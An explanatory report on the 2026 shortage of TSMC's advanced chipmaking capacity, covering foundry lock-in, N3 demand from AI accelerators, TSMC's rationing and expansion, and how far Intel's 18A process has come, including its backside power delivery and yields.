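# Intel and Samsung as alternatives to TSMC in the chip shortage of 2026

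## How chips are made to order, and why a design is tied to one foundry

By January 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips, had told Nvidia and Broadcom that they would get less capacity than they had asked for, according to The Information's *TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough* (2026). Within weeks some major customers were considering Samsung and Intel, according to TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026). The shortage raised the question of how much of TSMC's work those two companies could take over, and how soon.

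Most companies whose names appear on advanced chips, including Nvidia, Apple, AMD, Qualcomm, Broadcom and MediaTek, design the chips and pay a foundry to manufacture them. A foundry is a company, or a division of one, that makes chips designed by others. TSMC pioneered the business in 1987, and in 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers, according to its annual report for that year. Google, Amazon and Meta now design AI accelerators (chips built to train or run AI models) for their own services, as Design & Reuse's *AI-Driven Foundry Boom* (2026) notes. Some of these orders go through another company. Broadcom, for example, places the orders with TSMC for Google's accelerators, which are called tensor processing units (TPUs).

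### From design to finished chip

Engineers first describe an AI accelerator's behaviour in a specialised programming language, then simulate and correct that description for months. At this stage the design is not yet tied to a particular foundry. Software then translates the description into millions of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits such as logic gates or one-bit stores, and arranges and wires them on the chip. This physical design depends on the foundry's manufacturing process, so the designer has to choose a foundry first.

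The foundry supplies a process design kit, which contains the rules, models and files needed to design for its process. The rules include the smallest gap allowed between two wires. The models predict how fast a transistor will switch and how much current it will leak at a given voltage and temperature. Foundries release the kit in numbered versions while they are still developing the process. Early versions contain estimates that later change, so a customer that starts early may have to redo some of its work. Designers also buy finished blocks, such as the circuits that exchange data with memory, from suppliers that have built and tested them for that one process.

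Tape-out is when the finished design goes to the foundry for manufacture. Mask makers use the design files to produce a set of masks, which are plates that each carry the pattern for one printing step. An error found after tape-out can require new masks and add several months to the wait.

Chips are made on wafers, discs of silicon 300 millimetres (12 inches) across in advanced plants. Machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project a mask's pattern onto it, etch material away or add some, and repeat the cycle for dozens of layers. With the newest processes, a wafer typically spends three months or more in the plant. The industry usually measures a plant's capacity in wafer starts, the number of wafers it begins processing in a month. TSMC's plants had capacity for more than 17 million 12-inch-equivalent wafers in 2025, or about 1.4 million a month. Wafers for the most advanced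 chips, made at 3nm, brought in 24% of TSMC's wafer revenue that year, but they cost more than wafers made with older processes, so they must have made up well under a quarter of the total.

Each chip on a wafer is called a die. Machines test every die before the wafer is cut, and the share that work is the yield. A wafer has room for roughly 640 dies of 100 square millimetres, about the size of a phone processor, but only about 65 of 800 square millimetres, a common size for AI accelerators. The larger size is close to the maximum that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Large dies also have lower yields, because each is more likely to contain a fatal flaw. If 60% of the 65 large dies work, the wafer gives 39 usable chips; at 80% it gives 52. Customers usually pay by the wafer, so a foundry that charges less per wafer can still cost more per working chip if its yield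 is low.

A new process goes through risk production, in which the foundry makes small batches to check that it works before volume production. Engineers trace failed dies to particular machines and steps and correct the faults there. Yield normally keeps rising well after volume production begins, and the more wafers a foundry runs, the more failures it has to learn from.

The working dies then go to packaging, which gives them a protective housing and connections to a circuit board. An AI accelerator needs advanced packaging, which joins several dies, often with memory, into one unit. TSMC's main version, CoWoS, places the processor and stacks of memory side by side on a shared layer of very fine wiring. Intel's version, EMIB, connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges embedded in the base beneath them. Advanced packaging made up slightly over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025,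 up from about 8% the year before, according to the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

### What ties a design to its foundry

A designer who changes foundry can keep the description of what the chip does but has to redo most of the work that follows. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter* lists what is specific to a single process: the standard-cell libraries, the bought-in design blocks, the way power reaches the transistors, the timing of signals, and whatever the designer and the foundry have learned about yield. It concludes that for a leading-edge chip, "porting equals designing and validating from scratch", which takes years and costs millions of dollars with no guarantee of success. Dual sourcing, in which two foundries make versions of the same chip, therefore means paying for much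 of the design twice.

On the January call, an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, about losing customers to Intel. Wei said a customer needs two to three years to learn to make full use of a new process and design a product for it, then another one to two years to raise production to volume. He had an obvious interest in making a switch sound slow, but his estimate fits the way TSMC deals with its existing customers, who now begin working with it at least two to three years ahead. Tom's Hardware took his answer to mean that a customer choosing Intel in January 2026 would see meaningful volume around 2028 to 2030, though his figures add up to 2029 to 2031. A designer that had started work with Intel or Samsung before the shortage would reach volume sooner.

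### Why node names cannot be compared

A node is one generation of manufacturing process. Its name once corresponded roughly to a measurement, such as the length of a transistor's gate, but it has not for decades, and each company now picks its own labels. No important dimension of a "3nm" chip is three nanometres. In TSMC's version, the gates of neighbouring transistors are more than 40 nanometres apart. Intel's "18A" stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres, but it does not correspond to an important dimension either. In 2021 Intel renamed its "10nm Enhanced SuperFin" process "Intel 7", without changing the process itself, to match the labels of competitors whose 7nm processes had about the same transistor density.

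A useful comparison of Intel's 18A and TSMC's 2nm-class process covers how many transistors fit into a square millimetre, how fast they switch, how much power they draw, and what share of the dies work. The smaller number in 18A's name, which stands for 18 angstroms or 1.8nm, does not show that it is ahead. A single company's label can also cover several processes. TSMC's 2nm-class family, N2, entered volume production in the last quarter of 2025, and TSMC scheduled two extensions, N2P and A16, for the second half of 2026.

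The leading edge means the newest nodes in volume production. These are N2 and the earlier 3nm-class family, N3, at TSMC, 18A at Intel, and 2nm at Samsung. All three companies moved into 2nm-class production within about a year of one another, according to Borecraft's May 2026 blog post *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren't running the same race anymore*. TSMC still earned far more from N3 than from N2 in the third quarter of 2026, when 3nm processes supplied 33% of its wafer revenue and 2nm supplied 8%, according to Park Ji-eun (2026), in iNews24's *TSMC third-quarter net profit up 68.7%*.

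### The gate-all-around transistor

TSMC's N2, Intel's 18A and Samsung's 2nm use a type of transistor that N3 does not. A transistor is a switch. Current flows through a strip of silicon, the channel, and a voltage on an electrode beside it, the gate, turns the flow on or off. As engineers made the channel shorter, the gate controlled the current less well, and some leaked through even when the switch was off. Across billions of transistors, that leakage wastes power and produces heat.

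Chipmakers first dealt with this in the 2010s by standing the channel on edge as a thin fin, with the gate covering three of its sides. TSMC uses these transistors, called FinFETs, in N3. In a gate-all-around transistor, the channel is a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each one. To build it, the foundry lays down alternating layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, etches away the silicon-germanium, and fills the gaps with gate material. The gate's tighter control of the channel reduces leakage and lets the chip run at a lower voltage. Designers can also make the sheets wider for speed or narrower to save power, whereas in a FinFET they can change the channel's width only by adding or removing whole fins.

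Samsung was the first of the three to manufacture such transistors, in its 3nm process in 2022. Intel calls its version RibbonFET. TSMC calls its version nanosheet transistors, and N2 is its first process to use them.

Because the transistor changes, a company with a chip on N3 cannot carry its physical design over to N2 unchanged, even though both processes are TSMC's. It has to redo much of that work for any of the three 2nm-class processes, so changing foundry costs less during the move to a new generation than in the middle of a product's life. Staying with TSMC still has the advantage of familiar tools, suppliers and engineers.

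### Why only three companies compete

SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* calls Intel and Samsung TSMC's "only competitors" in leading-edge manufacturing. The main reason there are so few is the expense. Over the five years to 2025, TSMC spent $167 billion on plant and equipment and another $30 billion on research and development, and for 2026 it budgeted $52 billion to $56 billion for plant and equipment alone. Each generation also costs more than the last. TSMC said that N2 requires substantially more investment than N3 for the same monthly wafer capacity. A new plant takes two to three years to build, so a company has to commit the money long before it knows its yield or whether customers will come.

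Smaller foundries cannot spend on that scale. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry that abandoned its 7nm process in 2018, had revenue of about $1.79 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). At that rate, its revenue for a full year would be about an eighth of TSMC's 2026 capital budget. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, is limited instead by export controls, which bar it from buying the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that all three leaders use and only the Dutch company ASML sells. Rapidus, a Japanese company that started in 2022 with government backing, set a target of 2nm-class volume production in 2027.

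TrendForce put TSMC's share of foundry revenue at 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, against 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for SMIC. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* gives TSMC 73% for the same quarter. Both figures cover all foundry work, including cheap chips made on old processes, so they do not measure TSMC's share at the leading edge. For advanced processes alone, Deutsche Bank estimated TSMC's share at 95% in January 2026 and expected it to fall to 90% as customers look elsewhere, according to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki. That estimate is only a rough guide, because it is secondhand and the post does not define "advanced".

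Intel is not among TrendForce's ten largest foundries, but Tom's Hardware's *TSMC warns of Intel Foundry's growing prowess* calls it the second-largest in the world. Both rankings can be right, because Intel runs some of the industry's largest plants but uses them mostly to make its own processors and has few big outside customers. TSMC now prefers a wider definition of the market that includes packaging, testing and companies that make their own chips, other than memory. By that definition, the market was worth $305 billion in 2025, and TSMC's revenue of $122 billion gave it a 40% share.

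### Foundries that also sell chips

TSMC sells no chips under its own name, a founding principle that, according to its annual report, ensures it "never competes with its customers". Neither Intel nor Samsung can promise that. Intel sells processors for personal computers and servers, so AMD would be handing its designs to its oldest competitor if it used Intel's foundry. Samsung competes with Apple in phones and with Qualcomm in phone processors. Customers that compete with their foundry's owner have to trust the foundry to keep their plans from the owner's product teams, and to share out wafers fairly when there are too few. But a foundry with products of its own has a first large user for a new process, and does not have to persuade an outside customer to take the early risk. Intel began 18A with its Panther Lake laptop processor, and Samsung began its 2nm process with the Exynos 2600,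 a phone chip. Samsung's memory business also brings work to its foundry, because the stacks of fast memory in AI accelerators rest on a logic die. TrendForce listed orders for those dies among the new advanced work at Samsung's foundry in the second quarter of 2026.

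## Why TSMC ran short, and what was reported in January 2026

Brett Simpson, an analyst at Arete Research, said on TSMC's January 2026 earnings call that the company had been short of supply for its AI customers since 2024. At first the main limit was advanced packaging. By early 2026 the wafers themselves had run short, especially those made with N3.

### How demand for N3 outran supply

N3 started as a process for phones and personal computers. TSMC began earning revenue from it in 2023, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. The first version had yield problems and cost too much for the transistor density it added. More designers adopted a later version, N3E, which costs less because it needs far fewer layers of extreme-ultraviolet lithography. Apple used N3 for iPhone and Mac processors, and Qualcomm and MediaTek used it for phone chips. Even Intel bought N3 wafers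 for two families of PC processors.

Most AI accelerators stayed on older processes during those years. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, uses 4NP, part of TSMC's 5nm-class family. Then the large designers all moved to N3 at about the same time. Google had its seventh-generation TPU in production on N3 during 2025. Amazon started wafers for its Trainium3 accelerator early in 2026, and Nvidia began raising output of Rubin, Blackwell's successor, the same year. AMD already used N3 for its MI350X and kept it for parts of the next model, the MI400. Meta's accelerators followed in smaller numbers. Nvidia's and Broadcom's newest processors and network switches for AI data centres also use N3.

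Demand for the older 5nm-class process did not fall as Nvidia asked for more N3. SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwell chips than Rubin chips in 2026, and Blackwell still required large numbers of 5nm-class wafers.

Customers' total demand for computing was also growing. TSMC's C.C. Wei attributed this partly to AI agents, which use far more computing because they carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors in January that his company kept building what it thought was an aggressive amount of capacity and then wanting more, according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. Agents also raised demand for ordinary server processors, and TSMC makes most of the newest ones too.

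SemiAnalysis estimated in March 2026 that AI chips, including the processors and network chips around the accelerators, would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026, with phone chips and other processors taking most of the rest. It projected that AI's share would rise to 86% in 2027. If N3 output stayed flat, AI chips would get over 40% more wafers and everything else would get about two-thirds fewer. TSMC is adding capacity, so the actual cut would be smaller, and some phone designers had planned to move to N2 anyway. Both percentages are outside estimates. TSMC publishes its revenue by process and by product type, but not the share of N3 output that goes to AI.

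TSMC had little spare N3 capacity because it had spent cautiously. It spent $167 billion on plant and equipment from 2021 to 2025, $101 billion of it in the last three years. Annual spending averaged $33 billion in 2021 and 2022, fell to about $30 billion in 2023 and $29.8 billion in 2024, and passed its earlier peak only in 2025, when it reached $40.9 billion. The dip followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when TSMC's customers were starting an enormous expansion of computing, and SemiAnalysis describes TSMC as "caught flat-footed".

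TSMC was cautious about expanding because a chip plant costs almost as much to own when it is half empty as when it is full, and demand outside AI was weak until 2025. Wei said in January that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment on this scale would be a disaster for TSMC. Scarcity also hurts TSMC less than it hurts its customers, because full plants are profitable. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, and Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, listed high use of the plants among the main causes of its profitability. This evidence does not show that TSMC held back supply on purpose.

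TSMC did not normally add capacity to a node once it had reached its planned size, Wei said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). This long-standing practice suited a market in which the largest customers soon moved on to the next process, but it worsened the shortage at N3, where a new group of very large customers arrived about three years after production began.

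TSMC could not fix the shortage quickly by buying more machines, because chipmaking equipment has to stand in a clean room, a hall with filtered air and a vibration-resistant floor, and TSMC had no spare clean-room space for N3. A new plant takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full volume. SemiAnalysis concluded that TSMC could not meet demand in full for the next two years. It expected the company to run its N3 lines above nominal capacity in the second half of 2026, partly by sending some production steps to other plants.

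The size of the gap is uncertain. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said he thought analysts were assuming that demand for 3nm and newer processes exceeded supply by 30% to 50%, and asked whether the true figure was much larger. Wei declined to give a number but called it "a very big gap". By late June customers were waiting more than a year for 3nm orders, according to a headline from the Taiwanese trade newspaper DIGITIMES (2026).

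### How TSMC rations wafers

In a shortage, customers have a reason to ask for more than they need, and rivals may each plan for sales that only one of them can win. Wei said in July that he believed every customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand by adding up its customers' product plans and comparing the total with a forecast for the whole market. It also questions the cloud companies that buy its customers' chips and checks the progress of their data centres, including the buildings and racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage.

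TSMC then has to decide how to divide the available wafers among its customers, because it keeps prices below the level at which demand would match supply. Memory makers have largely let prices rise to that level, but TSMC describes its pricing as "strategic, not opportunistic". Wei joked in July that he would like to charge four or five times as much, but said his customers could not survive it.

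Wei said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". But SemiAnalysis calls TSMC a "kingmaker" and says AI customers came ahead of phone and PC makers in 2026, and a March DIGITIMES article is titled *TSMC prioritises AI, core clients; 3nm capacity remains constrained*. Both could be true if TSMC applies the same commercial rules to everyone and those rules suit AI companies. AI chips are large and need complex packaging, so each brings in more money. Their buyers also commit years ahead, while phone sales are barely growing.

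The shift in the sources of TSMC's revenue fits the outside accounts. High-performance computing, which includes AI accelerators, server and PC processors, and network chips, made up 36% of revenue in early 2020, according to SemiAnalysis. Its share rose to 58% in 2025 and 68% in the third quarter of 2026, when the share from phones was down to 21%.

By January 2026, Apple was losing the preferential access to TSMC's newest processes that it had held for more than a decade, according to DIGITIMES's *TSMC updates* (2026). That month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* projected that TSMC's revenue from Broadcom would grow 132% in 2026, mostly because of Google's TPUs, and that Broadcom would rise from seventh to fourth among TSMC's customers.

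A chip designer that cannot get enough N3 wafers can sell an older chip for longer or move to N2 early. It can also try another foundry, but that would help little with the current year's products.

### The reports of January 2026

The Information, a technology news site, published its report on 14 January, as Newsquawk's *TSMC (TSM) can't make AI chips fast enough* (2026) confirms. Part of the story was already public. In November 2025 Wei told reporters, with Huang beside him, that Huang had come to Taiwan to ask for more chips, and Huang confirmed it. The Information added, citing two people with direct knowledge of the discussions, that Broadcom had also asked repeatedly and that TSMC had refused part of what Nvidia and Broadcom requested.

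That testimony is anonymous, but later statements support it. In March, Broadcom executives told reporters that TSMC had reached production limits and that this was restricting the supply of AI chips in 2026, according to Particle News' *Broadcom Says TSMC Has Hit Capacity, Creating a 2026 AI Chip Bottleneck* (2026). Particle News is an aggregator, so it is only a secondhand source for the briefing. TSMC itself provided stronger support one day after The Information's report.

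On the earnings call of 15 January, Wei said capacity was "very tight" and TSMC would have to work extremely hard in 2026 and 2027 to narrow the gap between supply and demand. He had asked cloud companies whether a lack of electricity would hold back their data centres. One told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that first. Wei also said the new spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. He hoped the gap would narrow in 2028 and 2029. He did not name the customers that had received less than they asked for.

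The claim that customers were looking elsewhere came mainly from a Deutsche Bank research note by a team under Sanders. Banks write such notes for clients, and this one became public secondhand when Jukan, a well-known leaker of technology news, described it on X on 19 January. The Taiwanese site TechNews reported on his post the next day, and the forum user jiakun0618 then posted an English version on SemiWiki, titled *TSMC faces a capacity shortage, leading six major foundries to choose Samsung*. The title contains a mistake, since the six companies design chips and do not own foundries.

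According to that version, Deutsche Bank found that TSMC had sold all its 3nm capacity for 2026 and that orders were backing up into 2027. Its analysts judged TSMC's 2025 spending plan "too conservative" for the demand that followed. They had expected a 2026 budget of $50 billion, and other analysts had expected $46 billion on average, but TSMC's range was higher than both. The analysts concluded that Apple, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Qualcomm and MediaTek now had to consider Samsung and Intel, despite both foundries' mixed records.

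The analysts thought Samsung had a better chance than Intel. They expected most customers looking for a second supplier to consider Samsung's plant in Taylor, Texas, and SF2P, the improved version of its 2nm process, first. They thought Qualcomm and AMD were the most likely to choose Samsung, while Apple and Broadcom were reportedly evaluating Intel's technology. The analysts saw potential in 14A, the process Intel plans after 18A, but warned that "there is still much work to be done".

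The forecast that TSMC's share of advanced foundry work would fall from 95% to 90% also comes from the note, though the SemiWiki version gives no year for it. Such a fall would double the share left for Samsung, Intel and TSMC's other competitors from 5% to 10%, while TSMC would lose about one-twentieth of the business it would otherwise have had. If the whole market grew by 30% in the meantime, TSMC's sales would still rise by about 23%.

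All this is a bank's reading of the market, and the bank names no signed contract. Evaluating a foundry also means little in this industry. One participant in the SemiWiki discussion had heard that everyone was evaluating Intel, just as they had between 2021 and 2023, and said what mattered was who had committed to it. The same person pointed out that a design begun at Samsung in 2026 would not need volume for two to three years. A chip designer that moved because of the shortage was therefore betting that TSMC would still be short in 2028 or 2029. Another participant doubted that it would be. This person said that TSMC builds capacity to match signed agreements, and that its N3 customers had wanted more than they signed for. For N2, the same participant said, TSMC knew that it had won nearly all the designs and could build enough capacity.

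More articles followed within days but added little independent evidence. In *TSMC's capacity crunch leaves door ajar for Intel and Samsung*, Van Gerven (2026) took the news about Nvidia and Broadcom from The Information and reasoned that other large customers must be in the same position. A separate report late in the month was about Apple and Nvidia.

### What TSMC did to add supply

TSMC raised its spending plans twice after January. In April it said the 2026 total would be near the top of the $52 billion to $56 billion range, and in July it set a new range of $60 billion to $64 billion. The midpoint of the new range is about 50% more than TSMC spent in 2025. TSMC assigned 70% to 80% of the money to advanced processes, about 10% to speciality processes, and the rest to packaging, testing and mask making. Wei attributed the July increase mainly to stronger demand and secondly to higher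 equipment prices, so not all of it will add capacity.

TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. The total, $40.6 billion, was nearly as much as it spent in all of 2025. It had to spend more than $19 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its spending range for the year. For 2027, Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion (Zhang Yaqi, *TSMC earnings call*, Wallstreetcn, 2026). TSMC said in October that it was too early to give a figure.

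In April TSMC dropped its practice of not adding capacity to an established node and announced three new sources of N3 wafers. It added another in October and brought the Arizona date forward slightly. It is also expanding two sites in Taiwan for N2.

| Site | Process | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, Taiwan | N2 | Began in the fourth quarter of 2025; TSMC expects the N2 family's yearly capacity to more than double in 2027 |
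| Tainan, Taiwan: new plant | N3 | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona: second plant | N3 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, Taiwan: further plant | N3 | First half of 2028 |
| Japan: second plant | N3 | 2028 |

These dates mark only the start of volume production, and none of the new N3 plants could add to supply in 2026. TSMC therefore depended on getting more from its existing plants that year. It converted 5nm equipment to make N3 wafers, shared work among its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines, and raised the output of existing machines. Wei said that using AI in TSMC's plants had improved productivity by 1% or 2%. TSMC also planned to close two old plants that process smaller wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production.

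In January 2026, TSMC expected its revenue to grow by close to 30% that year, and by October it expected about 44%. Wafer output grew more slowly than revenue, which also rose because of higher prices and a shift towards more expensive processes. TSMC's total capacity had historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year, according to *TSMC sees no sign at all of slowing chip demand* (Park Ji-eun, iNews24, 2026).

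TSMC plans further expansion, but the dates are less certain. In July it added $100 billion to its planned investment in Arizona, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the money would pay for perhaps four or more additional plants, some of them for packaging, but that the schedule depended on the market. In Taiwan TSMC plans 13 plants for leading-edge chips and advanced packaging over several years. It is also preparing A14, the generation after N2, for volume production in 2028.

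TSMC's new N3 plants should all be running by the end of 2028. By Wei's estimate, a customer that began moving a design to Intel or Samsung in January 2026 would reach volume production there between 2029 and 2031. The move would help only if demand kept growing faster than TSMC could add capacity, or if the customer wanted a second supplier for other reasons.

### Supply and demand in October 2026

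On TSMC's earnings call of 15 October, Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large, according to Yicai's *TSMC's quarterly net profit hits a record* (Zheng Xutong, 2026). He could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC was building. In January he had hoped for some relief in 2028 and 2029. By July he expected demand to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030, with a possible dip along the way.

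Park reported that TSMC also expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even though the first of the new N3 plants should open in 2027. Equipment was still hard to get. Investors worried that AI companies might slow development or run out of money for data centres, and Asian chip shares fell sharply on the day of the call. TSMC replied that it had already allowed for its customers' finances and power supply, and had sent its own teams to inspect American data centres. It still estimated that demand exceeded supply. TSMC has an interest in saying so, but it was also committing more than $60 billion in a single year based on that estimate.

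Wei's public position on competition changed during the year. In April an analyst asked whether TSMC would spend more to stop customers from going elsewhere. He said TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand, not competitors. In July he said the company considered the competition every time it made such a decision. In October, according to Zhang's Chinese transcript, he said it had no intention of leaving business to others and wanted every opportunity it could get. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who took the call as a sign that TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

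By then, TSMC was building nearly 20 plants around the world and had sent a team to assess sites in Texas. It was also discussing the use of capacity at Terafab, a chipmaking project started by Tesla and SpaceX, on the condition that TSMC run any plant involved.

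## Intel's 18A process and how far it has come

Intel shipped its first chips made with 18A at the end of 2025, weeks before TSMC's shortage became public. The process introduces both gate-all-around transistors and backside power delivery, which Intel calls PowerVia and which feeds current to the transistors from underneath. TSMC left backside power out of N2 and planned it for the later A16. In Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for the 22 January call, chief financial officer David Zinsner said Intel was the only manufacturer selling chips with both features.

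### How backside power works

A chip has signal wires, which carry data between transistors, and power wires, which supply the transistors with current. In a conventional chip, both run through the same stack of a dozen or more metal layers above the transistors. Current enters through thick wires at the top and passes down through progressively thinner ones. Thin wires have high resistance, so some of the voltage is lost. The power wires also take up room in the lowest layers, where signal wires are most crowded.

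Advanced chips often run at well under one volt, so small losses matter. If the supply is 0.75 volts and the wires lose 0.05 volts when a block of transistors suddenly becomes busy, the transistors get only 0.70 volts and switch more slowly. Designers have to set the supply voltage high enough to cover the worst case. Power use rises roughly with the square of the voltage, so raising the voltage by 5% increases power use by about 10%.

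With PowerVia, Intel builds the transistors and signal layers on the front of the wafer, then bonds the front to a supporting wafer and turns the pair over. It grinds and etches away nearly all of the original silicon, leaving a thin layer that holds the transistors. Intel then builds thick power wires on the exposed back and connects them to the transistors through narrow vertical plugs. The contacts between the chip and its package also move to the back, so the current travels a short distance through wide metal.

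In 2024, Intel described the benefits of PowerVia as lower resistance and better signal routing. Its engineers had measured them in 2023 on a test chip called Blue Sky Creek. They added PowerVia to Intel 4, an older process whose FinFET transistors already worked, to separate the effect of the new wiring from that of a new transistor. The chip ran about 6% faster, and its supply voltage dropped about 30% less under load. In large parts of the processor core, working circuits filled more than 90% of the available area because the wiring no longer forced designers to leave gaps.

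For a later paper, from 2025, Intel built the same block of an Arm processor core in 18A and in Intel 3, its previous process. At 1.1 volts, the 18A version ran 25% faster at the same power, or used 36% less power at the same speed. It also fit about 30% more circuitry into each square millimetre. These gains come from the transistor and the wiring together. The comparison is with Intel 3, so it does not show how 18A compares with TSMC's N2.

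Backside power makes a chip harder to cool. In an ordinary processor, the back of the chip faces the cooler, and heat spreads sideways through several hundred micrometres of silicon, which conducts heat well. Intel removes most of that silicon and flips the chip. Heat then has to cross the signal wires, their insulation and the bonding layer before it reaches the silicon of the support wafer, so small busy areas get hotter. Intel's engineers reported that they could manage this on the test chip by allowing for it in the design. It is harder to manage in an AI accelerator, which draws far more power for hours at a time.

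Finding faults is also harder. Engineers usually examine a finished chip from the back, because infrared light passes through silicon and a laser can probe individual transistors. 18A chips have metal on both sides, so Intel had to develop other methods.

Bonding, thinning and the extra metal layers add time and expense, and each added step can ruin dies. Intel recovers part of the cost at the front of the wafer, where removing the power wires lets the lowest signal wires sit further apart, making them easier to print. On the test chip, the distance from one wire to the next in the tightest layer rose from 30 to 36 nanometres.

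### Panther Lake and the Arizona plant

Intel had tried to win outside customers for 18A well before the shortage. It released version 1.0 of the process design kit in July 2024. A month later, it reported that its first two 18A processors, Panther Lake for laptops and Clearwater Forest for servers, had booted operating systems less than two quarters after tape-out. It expected an outside customer to tape out a design in the first half of 2025.

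By the spring of 2025, 18A was in risk production, according to an Intel statement published by Zawya (2025). Intel had run its first wafers through Fab 52, a new plant in Arizona, but planned to begin volume production in Oregon and add Arizona later that year. Lip-Bu Tan, who became chief executive in March 2025, later said that 18A was "not good" when he took over. The remark appears in Nenni's *Intel CEO says foundry business is gaining momentum as customer interest grows*, a forum copy of a CNBC report from May 2026.

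Intel had promised to ship one version of Panther Lake by the end of 2025 and shipped three. It formally launched the chip at the CES trade show in January 2026, with more than 200 laptop designs from PC makers. Intel said the wafers were coming from both Oregon and Arizona. It had also finished version 1.0 of the design kit for 18A-P, the improved version of the process, at the end of 2025. Chip designers short of TSMC wafers could now buy a laptop and examine the chip themselves, whereas a year earlier they would have had to rely on Intel's presentations.

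Panther Lake is good evidence that Intel can make gate-all-around transistors with backside power in commercial quantities. It is weaker evidence that Intel can use 18A to make the chips in shortest supply. Panther Lake joins several dies in one package, and only the die with the processor cores is made on 18A. That die measures a little over 100 square millimetres, compared with about 800 for a large AI accelerator. Clearwater Forest, which Intel launched in the second quarter of 2026, also uses small 18A dies, stacked on larger ones made on Intel 3.

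Larger dies have lower yields, and the size of the drop depends on the defect density, the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre of wafer. If the flaws fall at random, the share of working dies is about e^(−DA), where D is the defect density and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Intel said in September 2024 that D was below 0.40 for 18A. At exactly 0.40, 67% of dies of 100 square millimetres would work, but only 4% of dies of 800 square millimetres. If D fell to 0.10, the figures would be 90% and 45%. Designers reduce the losses by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty parts, and many accelerators are sold with some cores disabled. Even so, a process can yield well enough for laptop chips and still be too costly for large AI chips.

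### What is known about the yield

Intel has not published a yield for 18A. It describes the yield only in relation to its own targets, which are also private.

In October 2025 Zinsner suggested that yields might not reach an acceptable level until 2026 or even 2027, according to what appears to be an unofficial copy of a Verge report on Intel's third quarter. In January 2026 Tan said that yields were in line with the internal plan but "still below where I want them to be". By April they were ahead of internal projections, according to Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) for that month's call. In July they were ahead of targets Intel had set in March, according to that month's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), and Tan said he kept raising the internal targets. On its 29 October earnings call, Intel reported that yields had improved by a double-digit percentage and again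 beaten its forecasts, according to Kwon Bong-seok (2026), in ZDNet Korea's *Intel shares plunge despite higher third-quarter revenue*.

Tan made the most specific statement in May, when he told CNBC that best practice was a yield improvement of 7% or 8% a month, "and now I'm seeing it". He did not give the starting yield or say whether he meant percentage points or a relative gain. If he meant percentage points, a process with a yield of 60% would reach 100% in less than six months, so the pace could not last. If he meant a relative gain, the same process would rise to a little over 64% in the first month.

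Outside estimates of 18A's yield differ so widely that they may not describe the same thing. In August 2025 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that only about 10% of Panther Lake dies were good enough to sell that summer. Zinsner told the agency that the true figure was higher. Analysts at the bank KeyBanc had put the yield at about 55% a few weeks earlier, and in January 2026 they raised their estimate to more than 60%. The estimates may differ because a die can be free of fatal flaws and still run too slowly or use too much power to meet its specification, which would make a count of working dies much higher than a count of dies fit for sale. The analysts do not run Intel's tests and base their numbers on conversations with suppliers and customers.

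Intel said in July that it had cut the cost of its main Panther Lake model by roughly 50% since the start of the year, and expected to cut it by another 20% by the end of the year. In October it said the cost of making 18A wafers had fallen by about 40% since the first quarter. The two figures measure different costs over different periods, so the lower figure in October does not mean that costs had gone back up.

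Doubling the yield would halve the cost of each working die, so the savings are consistent with a large rise in yield. But the size of that rise can't be worked out from the savings alone, because Intel's stated causes include a fuller plant and less time in production for each wafer, both of which also make wafers cheaper.

In the second quarter of 2026, 18A output was more than 50% higher than in the first quarter and about 25% above Intel's target. Kwon reports that 18A chips' share of Intel's PC processor revenue rose from less than 5% in the first quarter to about a third in the third quarter. Shipments of Wildcat Lake, a cheaper 18A laptop chip, rose by about 70% in the third quarter. Selling that many chips at the 10% yield that Reuters described would have been ruinously expensive for Intel.

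### The foundry division's losses

Intel reports its factories as a separate business, Intel Foundry, which sells wafers to the company's product groups and to outside customers. The division lost less money in each quarter of 2026.

| Quarter | Foundry revenue | From outside customers | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $4.5 billion | $222 million | $2.5 billion |
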